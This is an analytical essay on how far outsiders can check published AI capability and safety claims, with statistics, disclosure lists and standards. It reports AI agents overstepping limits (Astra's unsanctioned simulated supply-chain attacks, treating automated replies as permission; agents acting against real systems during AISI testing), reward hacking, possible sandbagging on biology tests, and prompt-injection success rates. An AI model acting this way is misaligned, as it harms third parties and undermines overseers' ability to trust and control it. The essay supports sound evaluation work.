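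The faults in Claude Code that Anthropic's own tests at first missed are a harder case. If Anthropic had listed its test conditions, including the builds its staff used and the smallest drop in quality the tests could detect, a reader could have seen that the tests didn't represent what customers were using. But one of the faults appeared only in stale sessions, and few people would have thought to list the age of a session unless they already suspected that it mattered. Records of ordinary use, like Stella Laurenzo's session files, are valuable because they can include conditions that nobody thought to test.

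## Which published capability and safety claims outsiders can check

To reproduce a result, an outsider needs the stored answers. To replicate it, they need the same tasks, model version and settings. For many of the claims that matter most for safety, a company or a government institute keeps at least one of these to itself. Six claims published in 2026 differ widely in how much an outsider can check:

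- Aggarwal and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a public benchmark.
- Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists GPT-6.2 Astra as cheating in 0.8% of runs on a private test of reward hacking.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes, in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), how a version of Astra from before the public release attacked software that it had no permission to touch. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs.
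- Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August.
- Anthropic judges that Claude Opus 5.5 has reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for novel ones.
- Hong and colleagues (2026) found that novices who could use language models did no better in a biology laboratory than novices who had only the internet.

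| Claim | Who can reproduce it | Who can replicate it | Who can re-measure it | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astra on OSWorld | Anyone who gets the stored logs | Anyone with an API account, while OpenAI serves the same model | Anyone with an API account | Unannounced changes, retirement |
| Reward-hacking rate | Gray Swan, and outsiders as far as its published data allow | Gray Swan | Gray Swan | Private tasks |
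| Simulated attacks by Astra | AISI | AISI, if OpenAI provides the early version again | Anyone who has the scenarios, but with OpenAI's filters on | A version and settings that customers can't get |
| 26% of research work | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Confidential work records |
| Opus 5.5 is below CB-2 | Nobody in the strict sense, since it is a judgement | Experts who see the same evidence | Experts who see evidence about a newer model | Secret and partly dangerous evidence |
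| No benefit to novices | Anyone who gets the participants' results | A laboratory with volunteers, if the 2025 models still run | A laboratory with volunteers and current models | Cost, time, retirement |

### Public tasks and private tasks

The OSWorld score is the easiest of the six to check. If the published spread of 1.8 points is the standard deviation between runs, two averages of five runs each should differ by less than about 2.2 points 95% of the time. An outsider who repeats the test five times should get an average between 88.6% and 93.0%. Someone who gets 80% can compare scaffolds, settings and dates with Aggarwal and colleagues and has a good chance of finding the cause.

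Developers can train on public tasks, on purpose or because copies end up in the text they collect from the web. Nvidia released Model Risk Bench on GitHub on 1 December. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), it combines safety tests with "targeted post-training", so a developer can use the same suite to find a weakness, train the model to remove it and measure the improvement. This is a sensible way to improve a model, and anyone could replicate the improved score, but the score could still overstate how safely the model handles requests that aren't in the suite.

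Gray Swan keeps its tasks private to prevent this. NIST does the same in a programme it launched in July. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* explains that developers can submit models, which NIST tests on data they have never seen. Researchers can also contribute datasets and learn how leading models do on them. Participation is voluntary, and the programme starts with models that handle images and text in only three areas: quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. NIST warns against assuming that scores on so few tasks predict performance elsewhere, and says that publishing a result doesn't amount to government approval.

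When tasks are private, outsiders have to trust the tester's tasks and grader. OpenAI could find the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because the benchmark was public. If some of Gray Swan's 25 reward-hacking scenarios counted honest solutions as cheating, only Gray Swan and the people it showed them to could notice. A reasonable compromise is to publish a random fifth of the tasks and keep the rest private. Outsiders could then judge the quality of the tasks, and a model that did much better on the published fifth would probably have seen those tasks in training.

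Attack success rates also depend on how many attempts the tester counts. Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, measures the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which is 41 times as high. If the 15 attacks were independent, the rates per attack would be about 0.16% and 17.4%, and the second would be more than 100 times the first. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI announced a "hundredfold gap" between models in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, a press release for its own ranking of safeguards. Readers can't compare that gap with Gray Swan's without knowing how many attempts each figure is based on.

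### The two FrontierMath scores for o3

An older dispute, about OpenAI's o3, involved both private tasks and an unreleased model. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, most of which are unpublished. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, when other models solved at most 2%. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and found that it solved about 10%. Some readers concluded that OpenAI had exaggerated.

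| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The unreleased version now known as o3-preview | The released o3 |
| Computing power per problem | Very high | What the released model uses |
| Scaffold | OpenAI's own | Epoch AI's |
| Problems | 180 | 290 |
| Score | 25.2% | About 10% |

Chance doesn't explain the gap. About 45 of 180 and 29 of 290 are 15 points apart, which is roughly four standard errors.

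The different problems probably don't explain the whole gap either. If all 180 of the earlier problems were among the later 290, a model that still solved 45 of them would score at least 45/290, or 15.5%, even if it failed all 110 new ones. The released o3 solved only about 29. So the version, the computing power or the scaffold probably mattered as well, but we can't tell from the two scores how much each contributed. Epoch AI named a stronger scaffold, more computing power and the different problem set as possible reasons. TechCrunch pointed out that OpenAI's December chart also contained a lower figure, for less generous settings, which roughly matched Epoch AI's.

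Epoch AI re-measured o3's performance on a changed set of problems. Its result couldn't refute the 25.2%, because it tested the released o3 and not the December model. But it did correct the impression that people who bought access to o3 would get a model that solves a quarter of such problems.

A reproduction could have settled more. Epoch AI had the correct answers, so if OpenAI had shared its stored outputs from December, Epoch AI could have marked them without running any model and checked whether o3-preview gave about 45 correct answers.

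It wouldn't have shown whether the model had seen the problems before. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to many of the problems and solutions, which Epoch AI made clear to the public only after the December announcement. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI withheld some problems from OpenAI, and a much lower score on those would have been a warning sign. But with 50 such problems and a true score of 25%, the measured score would have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so this check could have detected only a large difference.

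### Versions and settings that customers can't get

AISI's September tests of Astra covered supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people install. AISI gave the model a cybersecurity exercise and used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate everything the tested model interacts with, so no real system was at risk. It also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

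Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports completed attack rates of 29.2% for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. If each model had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits these percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. With 48 runs each, a gap as large as the one between Astra and Sol would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But zero attacks by GPT-5.5 would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%, so the data wouldn't show that it behaves better than Sol.

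Astra often asked for permission before it attacked and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have recognized that it was in a simulation.

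An outsider could write similar scenarios and run them on the public version of Astra. A much lower rate would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI's classifiers would be on and the model version might be different. The same runs would be a fair test of another claim, that the public service blocks such attacks. The outsider would also have to allow for more randomness than usual, because a language model generates the simulated world, which can differ from run to run.

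AISI's newest test is even harder to repeat. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. An infrastructure fault cut one more run short. Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs put the true success rate above 78% with 95% confidence, so the small number of runs is not a serious weakness here.

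Cost is not a major obstacle either. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median costs per run of $168 for the newer model and $429 for the older one, so the 23 successful runs probably cost about $7,000 in total. But AISI hasn't released the network to outsiders, and it tested the models with their safeguards disabled.

A mistake in the set-up complicates any repeat of the test. AISI had meant the models to break into the network's external machines first, but a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services directly. AISI will correct this in the next version and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. That will be a better test, but a lower score on it couldn't show that the December result was wrong, so AISI would need to keep the faulty version to replicate its own finding.

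Outsiders had more evidence to check after an incident in July. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models, and had given the agents live internet access. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Most of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and some from Sol. Neither model was commercially available in the configuration AISI used, so outsiders can't measure how often this would happen again. But the actions took place on other people's systems, where they can leave traces that neither AISI nor the developers control. OpenAI has published its own account, in which it attributes two actions to Sol and notes that nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet.

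### What only the company can see

Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside the companies. This is probably right, but it means that the company making the claim holds all the evidence. For example, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that Claude leads, with people supervising, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings behind this index.

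A biased rater could distort the index in either direction. Suppose the rater recognises 90% of the work that Claude led and wrongly credits Claude with 10% of the rest. A measured 26% would then mean a true share of 20%, since 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%. The rater can't have been making errors of that size in February, because the index would have been at least about 10%, and it was under 1%. But the February figure doesn't limit later errors if Anthropic changed the rater or its instructions in between, or if human-led projects now look more like Claude's.

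An auditor with access could settle most of this with modest effort. Human raters could rate 400 randomly chosen pieces of work from August, without seeing the model's ratings, and estimate the share to within about 4 percentage points. They would also need to rate a few hundred pieces from February to check that the same standard applied in both months. The auditor could publish the two shares without revealing any of the research.

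Threshold judgements are harder to check because they combine many pieces of evidence that the developer weighs. "Opus 5.5 has reached CB-1" resembles an existence claim, and a good demonstration would support it. "It hasn't reached CB-2" is an absence claim about help with weapons that nobody has made yet, and even experts with full access could disagree about it. Outsiders can repeat some of the public biology tests that inform such a decision, but they can't see all the other evidence Anthropic considered, some of which would be dangerous to publish.

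In the same card, Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developers don't want) as "low". Repeated runs can't confirm or refute that rating until Anthropic ties it to a rate or to a list of things the model must not do. OpenAI clarified a related point six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), revising the alignment section to say that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

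Outsiders have less reason to doubt a developer who says its model has crossed a threshold, since this usually commits the company to expensive safeguards. OpenAI says this of GPT-6.2 Astra, which it treats as Critical in cybersecurity and High in AI self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz credits the company for admitting the self-improvement rating. His doubts are about the thresholds OpenAI says the model has not reached. He thinks the model probably doesn't deserve a Critical rating in biology, but he isn't sure, partly because some of its biology scores fell slightly and it may have recognised the tests or held back.

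A developer could make a "not crossed" judgement easier to check by writing down beforehand which results would change it. If Anthropic had specified a task and a score that would count as reaching CB-2, a government institute with access to Opus 5.5 could run that task and publish only whether the model reached that score.

### A trial with human volunteers

Hong and colleagues measured whether a model helps a person do laboratory work, which no benchmark can measure. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone, on tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group. These percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76.

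So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a considerable effect. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with a model to 6 points better, and a 6-point gain would nearly double the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. It is fair to say that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but the trial doesn't show that they gave no help.

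Anyone with the participants' results could recompute the percentages and the interval. Replicating the trial takes a suitable laboratory and months of work, and providers may retire the models before it ends. For most decisions, repeating the trial with current models would be more useful, because those decisions depend on what today's models can do for a novice. No comparable trial with models from 2026 seems to have appeared, so the best evidence about people in laboratories comes from models more than a year older than those companies are now assessing.

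### Who re-tests now

Epoch AI and ARC Prize use most of the models they test in much the same way as any paying customer. They can publish whatever they find, and other customers can often repeat at least part of their work. But they can say little about a model with its safeguards off or one that a developer hasn't released.

Gray Swan licenses anyone to reuse the data behind its charts, and it provides a log of changes and a way to report errors. By early December its tracker contained reports on 78 models. It also runs public competitions in which people try to make anonymous models misbehave. In the November round, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 succeeded. With this many attempts, chance has little effect on the overall success rate of 2.8%, but that rate describes only these participants and the attacks they tried.

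Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, but its independence is still open to question, because its website lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the organisations that trust it. Nvidia is also a partner, on a set of 12 new benchmarks, but its Nemotron did worst on prompt injection, so the partnership evidently didn't get Nvidia a good result.

Government institutes and a few private organisations get more access. Under voluntary agreements with developers, AISI tests unreleased versions with the filters off. It publishes rates, technical reports and detailed caveats, but keeps many of its tasks private. AISI lists an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3's cyber abilities, done jointly with its American counterpart, CAISI. Kimi K3's weights are public, so an outsider would need only the tasks to repeat the assessment. The security company Irregular tests models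 on real software without planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with Sol on the same snapshot of the company's benchmark, so a change of tasks can't explain Astra's higher scores. It also reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which the software's makers could confirm without access to the benchmark or the model.

Special access often comes with limits on time and on what a tester may publish. According to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest*, METR had three weeks to test o3 before its release and found cheating in about 1% to 2% of the model's attempts. For its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR received sensitive information from OpenAI, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before publication. METR disclosed this in the report and said this was not the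 case for its other reports. Readers therefore know that the review took place, but not what it removed, if anything.

OpenAI reports that in the summer of 2025 it and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and that both then published the results. A competitor has a good reason to look hard for failures but also a reason to present them unfavorably, which is less of a problem if both sides publish at once. Anthropic's further reason for the exercise is that designing a test of how an agent behaves in a difficult situation involves so many choices that no single team can explore them all. The results aged quickly, because by the time they appeared OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and described it as a substantial improvement in several of the areas tested.

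In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. According to the forum post *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic had already planned to invite METR to independently review incidents in which Claude models attacked outside systems, including Mythos 5's actions in AISI's July test. Such evaluators could check claims that other outsiders can't, like the 26%, because they could see the work records and the ratings. But an evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish a bad result gives outsiders little more assurance than the company's own staff. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets and dangerous details, so a reasonable agreement would let them remove specific passages but not the evaluator's numbers or conclusions.

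## What a developer must disclose for others to re-run a test

An evaluator who works inside a company can look up whatever the published report leaves out, but everyone else depends on what the developer discloses. Eleven pieces of information are enough for others to re-run a test, as long as the model is still available. The three main kinds of check need different parts of the list:

| Information | Reproduction | Replication | Re-measurement |
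| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact claim and its scope | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Model snapshot and test dates | Not needed | Needed | Helps to interpret a changed score |
| Serving settings and filters | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Scaffold and prompts | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Tasks | Only the answer key | Needed | Needed |
| Number of runs, and the rule for choosing among them | Needed | Needed | Needed |
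| Grader and its error rate | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Outputs of every run | Needed | Helps to explain a mismatch | Helps to explain a mismatch |
| Uncertainty | Outsiders can compute it from the outputs | Needed | Needed |
| Elicitation effort | Not needed | Needed for claims about a maximum or an absence | Needed for claims about a maximum or an absence |
| Changes of plan | Helps | Helps | Not needed |

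Reproduction needs only the claim, the answer key, the rule for the runs, the grader and the outputs.

### What fails when an item is missing

Others can't check an imprecise claim, because they don't know which test to run. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which describes a public database of AI test results, gives the example "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH". The score is the accuracy on the advanced problems in MATH-500, one of a family of benchmarks, as listed by the company Artificial Analysis. Someone who got 0.95 on a different MATH benchmark wouldn't have contradicted the claim.

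Without the snapshot and the dates, someone re-running a test can't tell replication from re-measurement. Reuel and colleagues found results for one model under the names "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and they match such variants to a common identifier. This makes sense for a catalogue, but a replicator needs the exact name the original tester requested, because "gpt-4" is an alias and "gpt-4-0613" is a snapshot.

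A developer must disclose the serving settings, including the temperature, the reasoning effort, the limit on answer length, the system prompt, the company that hosts the model, and which filters were on. An error in one setting can spoil a replication. For example, Anthropic's card for Fable 5 at first gave "max effort" for a result obtained at "high effort". If users can't set the temperature, the developer should write "provider's default" so that readers don't think it was left out by mistake.

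For an agent, the developer should publish the scaffold's code, its exact version identifier, and the versions of all the other software it needs. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, researchers repeating published studies had to fill in missing software packages and pick versions that seemed suitable. The developer should also publish the budget in tokens as well as dollars, because prices change.

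The task list should show which tasks the tester left out and when the answers were written. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a set of principles from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), gives the example of a test that asks who the current Prime Minister of Canada is. After a new Prime Minister takes office, a replicator using the old answer key would mark correct answers wrong.

If the developer doesn't give the number of runs and the rule for choosing among them, a reader can't tell whether a score is an average or the best run. The developer should also count the runs that crashed, because leaving them out can raise the score.

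If the grader is a language model, outsiders need its version, its prompt and its error rate. Suppose a developer's judge catches 90% of harmful answers, wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and finds that 5% of a model's answers are harmful. If t is the true rate, then

0.05 = 0.9 × t + 0.02 × (1 − t)

t = (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) ≈ 3.4%

Now suppose an outsider's judge catches 70% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. It would flag about 2.9% of the same answers. Anyone who knows both judges' error rates can work out that the two published rates, though different, fit the same true rate.

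Stored outputs make reproduction possible and let others find things the original tester wasn't looking for. Princeton researchers had a language model check transcripts from τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers, against rules such as charging the correct amount. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model tested, which the final scores would not have revealed. If a developer can't publish transcripts, the next best option is a table showing whether the model passed each task in each run. The table contains no sensitive text, and outsiders can use it to compute the spread between runs and find the tasks on which two tests disagree.

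A developer who reports uncertainty has to specify which kind. ISED recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations and gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval from 74% to 89%. That interval reflects uncertainty about how the model would score on other, similar questions, so the developer should also report how much the score varies between runs on the same questions.

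Elicitation effort matters most when a developer claims that a model can't do something. The developer should report how many configurations the testers tried, how long they worked and how much computing power they used. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to label each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test. An outsider could then count the attempts instead of relying on the developer's summary.

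Testers often have good reasons to change their plans. Adamczewski and Bloom removed one of Astra's successes from their Erdős benchmark after OpenAI published its prices, and they explained why, so readers can see both the old score and the new one. If a tester doesn't mention such a change, readers can't tell whether the result prompted it. One protection is preregistration, which the Network describes as agreeing on the approach before collecting any data. It calls this best practice, but none of the 635 benchmarks in Reuel and colleagues' database has a link to a preregistered plan.

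### What existing standards ask for

NIST's AI 800-2, the American draft guidance on automated tests, is apparently still a draft. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The Network's July guide links to the draft version, and no final one seems to have appeared by early December. On 24 November, NIST released a second draft, on measuring how much AI helps people with a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that American agencies now have to use for AI in official communications.)

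Other lists come from the Network, ISED, the European Union's Code of Practice and academic researchers. The academic lists include STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, and Zhu and Zhang's proposal for stating how certain a tester is about the model's identity.

| Standard | What it asks for | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Documented settings, statistical analysis and qualified claims. It also suggests results for each task and, as an emerging practice, transcripts | A required number of runs, and the variation between runs on each task |
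| The Network's guide | Full logs, including the judge's, with the model version, host, code version, settings and discarded configurations | Tests of agents, safeguards and behavioural tendencies, and the interpretation of results |
| ISED's principles | Purpose, method, model and settings, uncertainty, limitations and conflicts of interest | The number of runs, stored outputs, discarded configurations and changes of plan |
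| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3 of the safety chapter | Evaluations that demonstrate reproducibility | A guarantee that outsiders get what they need to re-run a test |
| STREAM | A description of the test in the developer's report | A format for the records of individual runs |
| Zhu and Zhang's proposal | The level of certainty about the model's identity, and the settings | Its subject is identity, so it offers little help with elicitation effort |

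The entry for the NIST draft draws on Princeton University's comments on that draft, and the entry for STREAM draws on Reuel and colleagues' comparison of reporting formats.

The gaps in the Network's guide matter a great deal for safety claims, because it formally excludes the kinds of test that measure how often a model refuses requests, how often it lies, and in what share of runs an agent attacks other systems. It refers readers elsewhere for agents and for studies of human volunteers, which NIST's November draft also addresses. Still, someone testing refusals could just as well keep the logs the guide recommends.

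The European requirement is the only one on this list backed by a regulator, although developers sign the Code voluntarily. Developers must demonstrate reproducibility to the regulator, but they needn't share a scaffold or a transcript with anyone else. The regulator could still make a big difference by asking developers to have someone outside the company re-run a few important tests.

None of these standards covers the full list, but a developer who followed the Network's advice on record-keeping would already have most of the information. The guide mostly leaves open how much of those records to disclose, and to whom.

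### How much testers publish now

Reuel and colleagues applied their format to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They counted each combination of model, benchmark and measure once and checked whether the record contained the minimum needed for a re-run. For an ordinary test, that is the temperature and the limit on answer length. For an agent, it also includes the scaffold, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits.

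| Measurement | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Combinations that lack at least one of the minimum fields | 48,698 of 50,461 (96.5%) |
| Combinations without the limit on answer length | 95.6% |
| Combinations without the temperature | 93.9% |
| Agent tests without an evaluation plan or limits | 100% |
| Minimum fields filled, in developers' own reports | 0.0% on average |
| Minimum fields filled, in outsiders' reports on the same models and benchmarks | 16.6% on average |
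| Fields filled in the full 28-field description of a benchmark | Median of 10.7%, or about 3 fields |

The averages for developers and outsiders cover the same 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, so the difference isn't due to outsiders choosing easier tests to document.

These figures cover only what reached the database, which may omit some of what the tester published. Reuel and colleagues collect results from testing software, leaderboards and volunteers. If a developer mentions the reasoning effort only in the text of a 300-page system card, the database may not include it. An average of exactly 0.0% probably reflects this in part. Some providers also don't let anyone set the temperature, so testers can't report a number for those models. But a setting mentioned only in a long document is of limited use to someone comparing dozens of models, and the developer could easily publish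 it in a table that software can read.

The minimum disclosure that Reuel and colleagues check for is very low. They acknowledge that it leaves out the random seed, the hardware and any measures to make answers repeatable. It also leaves out stored outputs. A result could therefore pass their check and still be impossible to reproduce.

Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Among 181 groups of results from several organisations, 94 (51.9%) contained scores that differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the 5% threshold ignores sampling variation. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two runs of the same test will differ by more than 5 points about 40% of the time. If the testers had reported their runs and uncertainty, readers could tell which of the 94 groups contain a real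 disagreement.

The software-engineering study shows what happens when researchers try to use the published material. It examined 85 papers from two 2024 conferences, all of which had run experiments with language models:

| Step | Papers left |
| --- | --- |
| Ran experiments with language models | 85 |
| Used OpenAI's models | 69 |
| Seemed to provide complete code and data | 18 |
| Turned out to be complete and able to run | 5 |
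| Results fully reproduced | 0 |
| Results partly reproduced | 2 |

The remaining three did not seem to be reproducible. (The researchers use "reproduced" for tests that collect new answers, which makes them replications or re-measurements in the terms used here.)

Thirteen of the 18 papers that seemed to provide complete material could not be re-run because something was missing, before the randomness or retirement of a model could matter. Better disclosure could have made it possible to re-run those papers, and probably many of the 51 others that used OpenAI's models but didn't seem to provide complete material.

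The result for the last five papers is harder to interpret. The researchers repeated each experiment, computed a 95% interval from their own results, and considered a reproduction likely if the original figure was inside it. If "fully reproduced" means that every figure in a paper has to pass, a paper with 20 independent figures would fail about 64% of the time even if nothing had changed. And with only five papers, the true success rate for such papers could be as high as 45% even if none of the five was fully reproduced.

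### One result from a system card

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos turned known Firefox crashes into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, with the safeguards off. This is how much of the list that headline result covers:

| Item | Covered by the headline | What a second tester also needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim and scope | Success on known Firefox crashes | Whether the claim extends to other crashes |
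| Snapshot and dates | Mythos 5.1 | The exact identifier, the dates, and access to the model |
| Settings and filters | Safeguards off | Reasoning effort and the limit on answer length |
| Scaffold and prompts | No | The tools, instructions, and time or token budget for each attempt |
| Tasks | Known Firefox crashes | The list of crashes and the version of the browser |
| Runs | 250 attempts | The number of different crashes, and any attempts left out |
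| Grader | No | The rule for deciding that an attack works |
| Outputs | No | The transcripts, or at least the result of each attempt |
| Uncertainty | Possible to estimate from the counts | How the attempts were spread over the crashes |
| Elicitation effort | No | The number of set-ups tried before the final one |
| Changes of plan | No | Any changes made after the first results |

A second tester would have to look elsewhere in the card for the missing items or ask Anthropic. The number of different crashes is especially important. If the 250 attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from about 95% to 99%. But if Anthropic made five attempts at each of 50 crashes, and all five failures were on the same crash, Mythos would have solved the other 49 every time. A repeat on the same crashes would probably give 98% again, but the interval for new crashes would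 run from about 89% to nearly 100%.

A second tester with access to both Mythos and the older Claude Opus 5 could first run the rebuilt set-up on Opus 5, with its safeguards in the same state as in Anthropic's test. Opus 5 succeeded in 52% of attempts in that test. A score near 52% would suggest that the set-up is about right, while a score of 20% would suggest a problem with the scaffold or the grader before the tester had spent anything on Mythos. A model in the middle of the scale is much better for this check than one at 98%, because its score has room to move in either direction.

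Anthropic would have a good reason to withhold transcripts of working attacks on a browser, but it could publish a table of passes and failures without revealing the attacks.

### Reasons for withholding, and what can replace publication

The strongest reason to keep test details secret is that some are dangerous. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon may need questions with detailed correct answers, and ISED warns that such material can't safely be published. It advises the same caution with successful methods for getting past a model's safeguards, since a full report would give attackers instructions.

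This is a good argument for withholding the tasks, the answer key, the transcripts and the attack prompts. But even for the most sensitive test, a developer can publish the model's identifier, the test dates, the number of runs, the judge's error rate and the hours that testers spent. For the tasks, ISED recommends explaining how the tester created and validated them, and possibly adding artificial examples. Readers could then judge whether the test is relevant, though they still couldn't run it.

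ISED also suggests giving different groups different amounts of detail. The public gets whatever helps it understand the results without helping attackers. Trusted bodies, such as governments and designated evaluation networks, can get more under suitable controls. The model's developer may need every detail to fix a weakness. When the developer runs the test itself, it already has those details, so the important decision is what to give the trusted bodies.

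Contamination of training data is a separate concern that applies even to harmless questions. Developers can also train on similar questions generated from a published test, so ISED thinks that only withholding a large proportion of a test substantially reduces the risk. It calls the right proportion an open question.

Publishing a small part and comparing the scores on the two parts can reveal contamination, but only if it is severe. Suppose a tester publishes 100 of 500 tasks, and a model would normally solve 60% of either part. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

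√(0.24 / 100 + 0.24 / 400) ≈ 0.055

or 5.5 points. The gap would have to be about 15 points for a single comparison to detect it 80% of the time. The main use of the published part is therefore to let outsiders judge the quality of the tasks.

The American government already holds back some test data. NIST's evaluation programme uses "sequestered data", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes another example, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve either good or harmful purposes. Scale AI, which sells data and testing services, developed it with CAISSI, the NIST centre that wrote AI 800-2 under its earlier name, CAISI.

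Scale AI tested about 30 models on DualChem. They were generally right about half the time, and the best scored about 67%. Outsiders can't verify these numbers without seeing the questions, but a partnership can give a second organisation the same test. An independent re-run by CAISSI would be much stronger evidence than a second run by Scale AI.

Holding questions back is less secure for models that run only on their provider's computers, because the tester has to send the questions to the provider, which could store them and use them in training. The tester can ask for a written promise not to do this, run the questions only once or twice, or replace some of them each year. Replacing questions makes old and new scores harder to compare, so the tester should keep the same core questions every year.

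Developers may also want to protect trade secrets, such as a scaffold that took months to build or a prompt that competitors could copy. They can put the code, tasks and outputs into a single file and publish only its hash with the score. If someone later disputes the score, the developer can give the file to an auditor, who can use the hash to check that nobody has changed the records since publication. A matching hash doesn't show that the records were honest or complete to begin with.

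Secrecy still prevents outsiders from replicating the test, so a trusted party has to do it for them. A government institute could receive the scaffold, the tasks and access to the snapshot, and run the test ten times. Without revealing the scaffold, it could then publish the average, the spread and whether its result agrees with the developer's within a margin chosen in advance. Like evaluators inside companies, the institute would have to be free to publish a bad result, and it should have no stake in the outcome. ISED's advice to disclose conflicts of interest is therefore as important for the trusted party as for the developer.

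The objection that disclosure is too burdensome is the weakest of the four for most items. The hard work is running the test, and a developer can write down the model's identifier, the settings and the number of runs in a few minutes. Transcripts are also cheap to store. Ten runs of each of 500 tasks, at 20,000 tokens per run and about four characters per token, would produce about 400 megabytes of text.

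Checking the transcripts for dangerous or private material before publication is the slowest part of disclosure. At ten minutes each, 5,000 transcripts would take more than 800 hours. The developer could instead publish the pass or fail result of every attempt and release 100 transcripts that an outsider picks at random. If the grader had made a mistake in 5% of all attempts, the sample would have a more than 99% chance of containing at least one. ISED says expectations should be proportionate to a system's risk and impact, so a developer could reasonably do less for a minor update than for a test that decides whether a dangerous model is released.

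A developer who withholds something should say so, explain why and name anyone else who has a copy. Reuel and colleagues' database can mark a field as empty, but readers can't tell from the mark whether the developer deliberately withheld the information or nobody recorded it. With a one-line note such as "Transcripts withheld because they contain working attacks; a government institute has a copy", a future replicator would know whom to ask.
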